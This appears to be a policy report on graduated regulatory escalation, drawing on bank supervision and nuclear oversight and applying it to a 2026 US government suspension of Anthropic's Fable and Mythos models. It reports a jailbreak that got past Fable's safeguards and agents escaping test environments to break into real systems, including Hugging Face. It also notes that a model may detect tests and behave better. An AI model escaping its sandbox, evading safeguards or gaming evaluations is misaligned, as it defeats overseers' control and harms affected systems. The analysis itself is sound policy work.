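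The first three ratios compare capital with the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. Each uses a different definition of capital, some stricter than others. The leverage ratio compares capital with average total assets, without adjusting for risk. One low ratio puts a bank in a lower category, so a bank with a leverage ratio of 3.5% is undercapitalized even if it has 9% total capital and 6% tier 1 capital.

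The OCC can still use some judgement. If a bank is in an unsafe condition, the OCC can treat it as though it were one category lower, after giving it notice and the chance of a hearing. But it can't use this power to move a bank into the lowest category, so closure under these rules depends on the number alone. It makes sense for the most severe step to be the most automatic, because regulators come under heavy pressure to give a failing bank more time. Regulators told GAO that the rules helped state officials resist that pressure.

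### How the tripwires performed after 2008

The financial crisis tested the system on a large scale. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010:

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Open but still in trouble | 223 |
| Dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
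| Open and no longer in trouble | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for another 25 banks that failed without triggering prompt corrective action. After controlling for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the estimate was not statistically significant. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

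The comparison also leaves out any failures that the system prevented. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the tripwires did little for banks that had already hit them, but weak on whether they kept other banks out of trouble.

One reason for the poor results is that a bank's capital falls late, because borrowers stop paying before the bank records the losses. At the end of 2007, troubled loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed and 1% at similar banks that survived. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. By the time capital ran low, many banks were deteriorating too quickly for the steps to work in order. Of the 270 that failed, 108 first came under the system in one of the two lowest categories, skipping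 the step that required only a plan.

Regulators usually knew a bank was in trouble well before it failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than 80% had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days, and 28% had faced none until the last 90. These figures later fell to 22% and 8%. Regulators had the information and the legal power to act sooner, but they weren't required to until capital fell.

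The Federal Reserve's inspector general and its counterparts at the other agencies (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the system appropriately but that its reliance on capital limited it. GAO wanted to add triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. The regulators studied the idea and decided not to recommend it to Congress. FDIC officials saw advantages in it but pointed out that the next crisis might have different warning signs from the last.

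### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without its capital first falling low enough to trigger intervention. Its parent company's common equity ratio was 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for institutions its size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The bank had invested in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and it relied heavily on deposits too large to be fully insured. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

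The bank had grown from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, so its supervision depended on where the size tiers fell. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised its threshold for heightened supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, in line with a new law. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve found that the higher threshold had delayed heightened supervision of the bank's parent company by at least three years.

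When the company crossed the new threshold in February 2021, staff described a "cliff effect". There was no defined plan for the handover, and the new team did not ask for twelve more people until March. Supervisors had not increased their scrutiny beforehand, partly because senior officials worried about applying the large-bank rules too early.

Analysts disagree about whether the lower tier caused the failure. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* (2023) accepts the criticism of weak supervision but argues that the deregulation was largely unrelated and that keeping the old rules would not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concedes that higher requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

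Slow escalation is easier to establish. In November 2021 the new team found that the bank was managing its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) below the expected standard. The team considered rating the parent company "Deficient-1" for governance, the second-lowest of four grades. But the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials decided they needed more support for a downgrade. They issued the rating in August 2022.

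That rating created a presumption that the Federal Reserve would take at least informal enforcement action. Officials began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an agreement in which a bank commits to fixing its problems. The draft had to go through several offices, and officials also considered whether to add the results of upcoming examinations. They were still working on it when the bank failed, almost seven months after the rating.

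The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had been "too deliberative" and too focused on collecting further evidence. Staff also said the culture changed after 2018, with pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to prove more before acting. So under the presumption, officials were expected to act, but they had no deadline for doing so.

The GAO found that the Federal Reserve's escalation procedures listed ten factors to consider, including the number of unresolved problems, without saying how many were too many. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many unresolved problems as the average bank in its supervisory group. Federal Reserve officials said that stricter criteria could leave examiners too little room to deal with new risks, although the agency later agreed to clarify its procedures. Another GAO report, *Bank Supervision* (November 2024), added that the Federal Reserve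 lacked enforceable standards on governance and risk management, which may also have slowed escalation.

Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC had raised concerns about Signature's liquidity in 2018 but took no enforcement action until the day before the bank closed. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider escalating any serious problem that a bank had left uncorrected for a full examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. The GAO objected that examiners could consider escalation and still do nothing, and the FDIC said it would require escalation.

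The Federal Reserve has since moved the other way. In January 2026 it ended the presumption of enforcement for companies with a Deficient-1 rating, and officials now decide case by case (Federal Register, 2025). The presumption remains for the lowest grade. Supporters of the change argued that a company with a Deficient-1 rating is not in immediate danger, and the Federal Reserve said that the old rule may have directed staff time towards financially strong companies. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, objected that the change would "reduce urgency to fix critical problems" (Federal Reserve, 2025).

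The Federal Reserve's evidence of financial strength was largely that these companies had plenty of capital. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company also had plenty of capital, so this is weak support for relaxing a rule meant to catch problems that capital doesn't show.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first assesses how much a problem adds to the risk of an accident. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, it gives each inspection finding and performance measure one of four colours. For many safety findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raises the estimated yearly chance of core damage, meaning serious overheating of the reactor's fuel. A green finding adds less than one in a million, a white one up to one in 100,000, a yellow one up to one in 10,000, and a red one more than that.

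The NRC then uses a table called the Action Matrix to turn the colours into a response. In simplified form, it has worked like this:

| Column | Typical reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything green | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two white results | Extra inspection of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result or several white ones | Broader inspection |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow ones, or lasting problems | Large inspection of the whole plant's management and safety |
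| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

The matrix sets the default response. Senior managers can approve departures from it, but they have to document them. An operator therefore knows roughly what response a yellow finding will bring, and mostly disputes which colour the finding should be.

Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant, moved most of the way up the matrix and later came back down. On 31 March 2013, a temporary crane collapsed there and dropped a generator part weighing more than 500 tons, killing one worker and injuring eight. The NRC sent a special inspection team within weeks but did not settle on yellow findings for both reactors until June 2014. In January 2015 it added yellow findings for poor flood protection, and in March it moved both reactors into column 4.

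A large inspection followed in early 2016, and the operator, Entergy, committed to a programme of improvements, which the NRC checked in stages. In June 2018 the NRC returned both reactors to column 1. The NRC had let the reactors run while they were in column 4, so the plant received intense scrutiny for three years without losing its income.

It took nearly two years from the accident to reach column 4. This delay was tolerable because the special inspection could begin before the problem had a colour rating. A regulator that had to finish rating the problem before investigating it would have been in a much worse position.

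The process has also missed a serious danger. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The plant's performance indicators had been green despite the damage. NRC staff had suspected cracks in plants of this type and had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency accepted the operator's proposal to keep running until mid-February.

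### Tests of responsive regulation

The examples from bank and reactor regulation show how particular systems worked, but not whether escalation in general makes companies behave better. Researchers have tested parts of that idea, with mixed results.

The most favourable evidence comes from the enforcement of American air pollution rules. The Environmental Protection Agency labels some repeat or serious offenders "high priority violators", who then face more inspections and larger fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, modelled how factories decide when to invest in cleaner equipment and fitted the model to enforcement records. They simulated a system that treated violators alike whatever their history. With total fines unchanged, pollution damage rose by 164% in the simulation. This estimate depends on the model being right about how factories weigh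 future penalties.

Surveys of companies have found much less support for responsive regulation. In *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked large Australian businesses how the competition and consumer regulator had treated them and how they had responded, and found only limited support for the theory. Surveys like this rely on companies to describe their own behaviour, and companies that got tougher treatment may have behaved worse to begin with.

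In 1991 Braithwaite, who helped develop the enforcement pyramid, and Toni Makkai compared the views of 410 Australian nursing home managers with their homes' inspection results. Fear of harsher penalties did little to explain which homes complied. That fits Braithwaite's view that many managers respond to persuasion, but it casts doubt on the pyramid's claim that the threat of severe penalties makes the rest comply.

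Inspectors may also find the theory hard to put into practice. Mascini and van Wijk (2009) found that inspectors at the Dutch food safety authority differed in how strictly they would respond to similar situations, and that businesses did not always experience the response as the inspectors had intended. A company can't learn from an escalation if it wrongly thinks the cause was a strict inspector rather than its own conduct.

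The pollution study examined the system closest to a graduated response with published triggers, and its results are the most encouraging. In the other studies, individual officials had more freedom over how to respond. This is consistent with escalation working better when companies can predict it, but four studies of such different industries can't establish that.

### Moving back down

Officials can lift a measure more easily if they decide at the outset what would justify lifting it. A bank leaves the undercapitalized category by raising its capital ratios, which it can calculate itself. Even then, it can't count as well capitalized while it is under an order to maintain a particular level of capital. Its parent company must also guarantee its recovery plan until the bank has been adequately capitalized for four quarters in a row.

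The NRC has likewise usually counted a serious finding for at least four quarters, and kept it open longer if the operator had not dealt with the cause. These delays keep a company from moving repeatedly in and out of a category. But they also mean that a company that fixes its problem in a month is still penalized afterward, and a year is a very long time for an AI developer.

A law must also specify what happens if officials do nothing. A measure can lapse on a fixed date unless officials renew it, or continue until the developer shows that it has fixed the problem. Automatic expiry protects developers from officials who forget or who have no incentive to admit a mistake. It is risky when a danger persists, because the developer can simply wait for the measure to lapse. For AI models, a sensible compromise might be a short suspension that expires unless officials find grounds to extend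 it. If they do extend it, the developer would have to show that its fix works before the suspension is lifted.

A single reassuring test would not be enough, because the model may have detected the test and behaved better than it otherwise would. Bank supervision is different, because a bank can disguise its accounts but being examined does not increase its capital.

### What carries over to AI

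The graduated system for banks is designed for trouble that builds up over months and that officials can measure as it grows. Those assumptions sometimes failed even in banking, and they fit AI worse. Officials can't count on a 631-day warning with AI, because a developer may release several models in that time. They therefore need to be able to skip steps in the graduated response.

GAO tested its warning signs against hundreds of failed banks. AI regulators have no equivalent record of failures, so their first thresholds will be partly guesswork. This is a strong argument against making severe steps fully automatic, and for revising the triggers on a schedule.

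Bank examiners could compare each bank with thousands of others. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so officials have few comparisons to make, and every severe decision will be conspicuous and politically difficult. But officials can get to know each company well, which no agency could do with every American bank.

The lesson about size tiers applies to AI companies, because a successful one could pass the revenue threshold in the California and New York laws within months. Officials should start preparing well before it does, and their superiors should not discourage them from examining the company early.

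The experience of Silicon Valley Bank suggests attaching a deadline to every presumption. A serious incident could automatically lead to an information request within two days. A confirmed dangerous capability could create a presumption that officials will limit access within two weeks or explain in writing why they haven't. Officials could still use their judgement about whether to withdraw a model, but the gravest findings could trigger a short automatic suspension while they decide. No government has tested such a scheme on AI, and these deadlines are only illustrations. Actual deadlines would need to be short enough to matter to a developer that trains a new model every few months, and long enough for a small office to check whether a warning is correct.

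## How the United States responded to its most capable models in 2026

On 2 June 2026 the American president ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took two of its models offline for everyone. For two months before that, officials had been learning what the company's newest models could do and had relied almost entirely on persuasion.

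### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

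Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to repair their own systems before attackers got similar tools. Restricting who can use a model is one of the stricter steps a government can take, but here the developer did it on its own initiative.

Officials knew about Mythos before the public did because Anthropic chose to tell them. The company said it had briefed senior officials, including at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, on what the model could do in attack and defence, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

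Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The administration had responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never given an American business. A judge had blocked the designation while the case continued. Yet by 17 April the White House was seeking wider access to Mythos for itself and described a meeting with Amodei as "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

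Later that month Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The White House had no licensing power over the model, so it could only ask Anthropic not to expand access.

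For a while, the government's requests to developers worked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials thought might have Chinese links. According to a source close to Anthropic, the developer quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked it to.

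This informal approval system was fast and required few resources, but no published rule made clear whether Anthropic needed permission to add names or was consulting officials as a courtesy. The longer list damaged national security officials' trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

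### The order of 2 June

The government also wanted a more regular arrangement. CAISI announced voluntary agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind to test their models before release, and the White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington.

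David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called that morning to warn that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, thought the draft was about as modest as federal action could be. Seventeen days before the Commerce Department's letter, they warned that if a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws at scale reached the public, the government would have no orderly process for responding. It would have only what the White House could "cook up in short order", which they called a recipe for overreach.

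Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the signed order reduced this to 30. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Its main provisions on new models are:

- The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities.
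- Developers may ask whether a model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and officials may choose together which trusted partners get early access.
- Nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The order would have given the government more information but no new way to act on it. It does not specify what should happen if the tests go badly, or if a developer and the NSA disagree about the result. Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, so it was still unfinished when Anthropic released its next models a week after the order.

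### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government and AISI were among those who had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

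The new information came from Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The government therefore learned of the suspected failure partly by luck, from a company with a financial interest in the developer.

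Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early on 12 June but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. Sources close to Anthropic say that the government called without warning at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models.

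Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction would apply "until further notice". The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

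On its face, the letter did not restrict American users. But it applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality immediately. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that cloud services generally know little more about a customer than an email address, an IP address and some registration details. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had cut off access to both models for all users.

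Lutnick may have intended this result. According to a reporter's post relayed by Backlist, Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant the model could not be available at all, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, the government used an export rule to order a full suspension.

### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak led Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked routine defensive work and none of the abilities that made Mythos unusual.

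Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it, agreed with it. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of line with the findings.

Officials disagreed. One told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level and so did not pose the same kind of threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. The government has not published a technical case for the order, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

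On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks like a false alarm. The officials' wider worry was more reasonable, because if a minor bypass had been found within days, a serious one might follow. Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. A brief pause to check Amazon's claim would therefore have been much easier to defend than the actual order, which had no end date and did not specify what would satisfy the government.

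### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

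Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but the ban applied worldwide.

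It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model, an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay on the server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power.

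Commerce relied on the concept of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under the law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that "release" has normally meant revealing something like source code, which a Fable user never sees.

Commerce could respond that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology slowly, because someone can put huge numbers of questions to the model and use its replies to train another, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign companies of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this response is weak, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can work back from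 it to the source code.

Legal scholars disagreed about how serious these problems were. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

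Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had meanwhile sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had done the technical evaluations, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the government had first asked Anthropic to pause or repair the model voluntarily. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria. A law that laid out the steps of a government response would have settled most of these questions in advance.

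### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks were deadlocked by the next day. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards, so Anthropic could not have met that condition.

The eventual settlement was more practical. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, a quick test before the order might have changed the government's decision.

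Commerce then restored access in stages:

| Date | Customers with access to Mythos 5 | Customers with access to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small number of trusted partners | General public |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US institutions | None |
| 1 July | Approved US institutions, with more under discussion | General public worldwide |

Mythos 5 was therefore unavailable to all customers for two weeks, and Fable 5 for more than two and a half weeks. The letter of 26 June exempted the approved institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement. Lutnick wrote in the letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for the institutions, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

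The government had gone straight to its most severe response, but it lifted the restriction in stages and in a sensible order. Known organisations, many of them responsible for protecting important systems, regained access first. Fable's public users followed once the new safeguard was ready.

Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter to Anthropic, he cited the company's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Financial Times report repeated in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Other developers cannot tell from either statement how strong their safeguards must be.

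Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily someone could obtain it.

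The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same work. If governments adopted a scale like this, it could become a useful trigger, because it would separate findings that justify a few questions from those that justify a suspension. But companies should not be the only ones scoring their own models.

The government influenced OpenAI as well as Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. It did so at the government's request, without the need for an export letter. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, although the order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licence. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* calls the outcome "an ad hoc licensing regime".

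### Agents outside their test environments

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their agents, which had got out of test environments. These incidents were more concrete than the Amazon finding because they had affected real systems, but the federal government had fewer ways to respond to them.

The voluntary review was for models being prepared for release. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was not being prepared for release, so a developer could have fully followed the order of 2 June and still had no reason to show officials such a model.

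An export order would not have addressed the problem either. It could stop foreigners from using a model, but the agents were running inside the companies' own tests. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but computer crime laws are mainly meant for deliberate break-ins, and prosecutors would struggle to apply them to a misconfigured test.

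A duty to report the incidents would have helped, followed by a power to inspect and require safer test environments. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face case, and the European Commission could demand answers but perhaps not much more.

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The 60 days allowed for designing the review framework ended on 1 August. Officials finalised the framework that month but did not publish it.

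Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a set of hacking tests would show attackers which abilities the government fears most and could let a developer train its model to fail them. But critics reasonably complained that keeping the whole framework secret favours large firms. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent ten weeks working with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and several security agencies. A start-up without those contacts can ask whether its model is covered, but it cannot look up how officials will decide or how long they will take.

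Frazier and Rozenshtein had noticed a related risk in May. If the test were classified and the government helped choose trusted partners, officials could favor some companies over others, and those not chosen might be less prepared for new attacks. The government could reduce both problems by publishing the procedure, the deadlines and a way to appeal, while keeping the test questions classified.

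A voluntary accord followed on 29 September, with four commitments and no penalty for breaking them. Under the enforcement pyramid, this is a reasonable first step, since most companies with a reputation to protect will keep a public promise if doing so requires little sacrifice. It is less clear that a company would keep a promise that meant giving up months of revenue.

The accord had some force because, after June, every developer knew that the government might take a model offline within a day. But this threat was poorly suited to enforcing a promise. Officials could hardly use it over a late report or an incomplete answer, and a company with good lawyers might expect to defeat it in court. That autumn, legislators tried to give such powers a firmer legal basis through several bills.

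### The December warning about cryptography

The government responded very differently to the next major discovery. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and both told the US government before they told the public.

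The companies did not name the affected algorithms or explain their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. It saw no immediate threat either. The public response consisted of warnings and faster replacement, with no restrictions on the companies' models.

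The milder response fit the danger in December, even though these weaknesses could matter far more than the flaws in Amazon's report. In June officials feared that the public could use Fable to attack computers, and cutting off Fable would have prevented that. In December the weakness was in the cryptography. Suspending a model would not repair it, and someone else might discover it with a different model or none. Replacing the cryptography protects people no matter who makes the next discovery.

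The government also had better information and more time. It heard directly from the developers, who were keeping the methods secret, and the models were not on sale, so nobody had to make a decision in 90 minutes. However, replacing cryptography across the internet is slow, so the warning will succeed only if organisations act on it before attackers work out the methods.

### Missing powers and other explanations

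The events of June fit the warning that a regulator with only one severe power will use it badly or not at all. No AI law let officials demand Amazon's evidence and Anthropic's reply, order an independent test within days, or require a better classifier while Fable stayed online. Just Security suggested that, without broader safety rules, one-off private orders might be Commerce's only option. An article in War on the Rocks blamed the lack of a trusted process for evaluating the claim and imposing "proportionate remedies".

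Anthropic wanted the government to have more formal powers too. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. In its statement of 12 June, the company said government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two sides might therefore have accepted a government-ordered fix with much less trouble, though a company may find it harder to welcome such a power when it is the one being regulated.

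But officials' lack of powers explains their treatment of Fable 5 better than their treatment of Mythos 5. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos 5. Officials could have exempted trusted partners and the company's own foreign staff on 12 June, using the same export power they used to exempt them on 26 June. They either chose not to or overlooked the option in their hurry. Many of the trusted partners were defending important systems, and CEPA argues that the suspension ended up hurting them.

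Export law offered little middle ground for Fable 5. An order limited to China and Russia would have changed almost nothing, because Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. Any order that covered foreigners everywhere would have taken the model offline. Officials could still have used the threat of an order to obtain a repair. Nobody could have met the demand they made in 90 minutes, but the new classifier was ready in about two weeks, so a two-week deadline might have achieved the same result without a shutdown.

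Haste explains much of what happened. Amazon raised the problem on a Thursday, and both models were offline on Friday night. Officials believed they were facing an emergency, so a legal power to order an audit would not have slowed them unless the law had also required them to check the evidence first or review the suspension within days.

Distrust probably mattered as well. The dispute with the Pentagon, the 50 extra names on the access list and the NSA's push for export controls all came before Amazon's report. Jack Shanahan, who once led the American military's AI centre, warned that people could easily see the order as politically motivated persecution, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the government was not concerned only with Anthropic. But Anthropic's letter threatened prosecution, and the public record does not show whether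 the government treated the two companies differently because of their models, their willingness to cooperate or their politics.

The lack of intermediate powers was a political decision. In May, the White House had cancelled even a voluntary review because it might become a licensing system, then signed a weaker version that explicitly ruled out licensing. Officials had planned no compulsory measures, so they had to improvise one when they thought they needed one. New powers would probably have made a milder response possible, and a duty to test the claim would have made that response more likely, but neither would have guaranteed it from an administration that already distrusted the company.

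## Writing the power to stop a model into law

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June gave no evidence, no end date and no conditions for lifting the restriction. A law written for AI could require all three. During 2026, members of Congress, an advocacy group and Anthropic proposed new laws. Most would let the government stop a model in some circumstances, but they differ over who decides, how much officials must prove, and what happens to the model while the company objects.

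### What the law has to settle

A law could let a cabinet secretary, a technical agency or a judge decide whether to stop a model. A secretary can act within hours but answers to the president and may know little about AI. A technical agency knows more, and a judge is more independent but needs time to hear both sides. A law can also combine these options by letting an official act first and a court review the decision later.

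The standard of proof covers both what officials must prove and how sure they must be. Suppose tests leave no doubt that a model has a 5% chance of helping someone cause a disaster. Officials could easily prove that the model poses a serious risk. But they would fail if they had to prove that a disaster was more likely than not, even though a chance of about 1% was enough to justify a two-week suspension in the earlier calculation.

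American courts usually give officials some leeway. Under the "substantial evidence" standard, a decision stands if a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, even if the judge would have decided differently. Under "arbitrary and capricious" review, the court mainly checks that officials considered the relevant facts and gave sensible reasons.

The law must also specify whether the model stays available during the dispute. A dangerous model that stays available can do harm in the meantime, but a developer that releases a new model every few months can lose most of one model's useful life to a suspension order that a court later overturns.

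Officials may also have to try milder steps first, such as giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. They need an exception for emergencies, but if it is too easy to claim, the requirement will have little effect.

### The proposals before Congress

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July the pair introduced part of it as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

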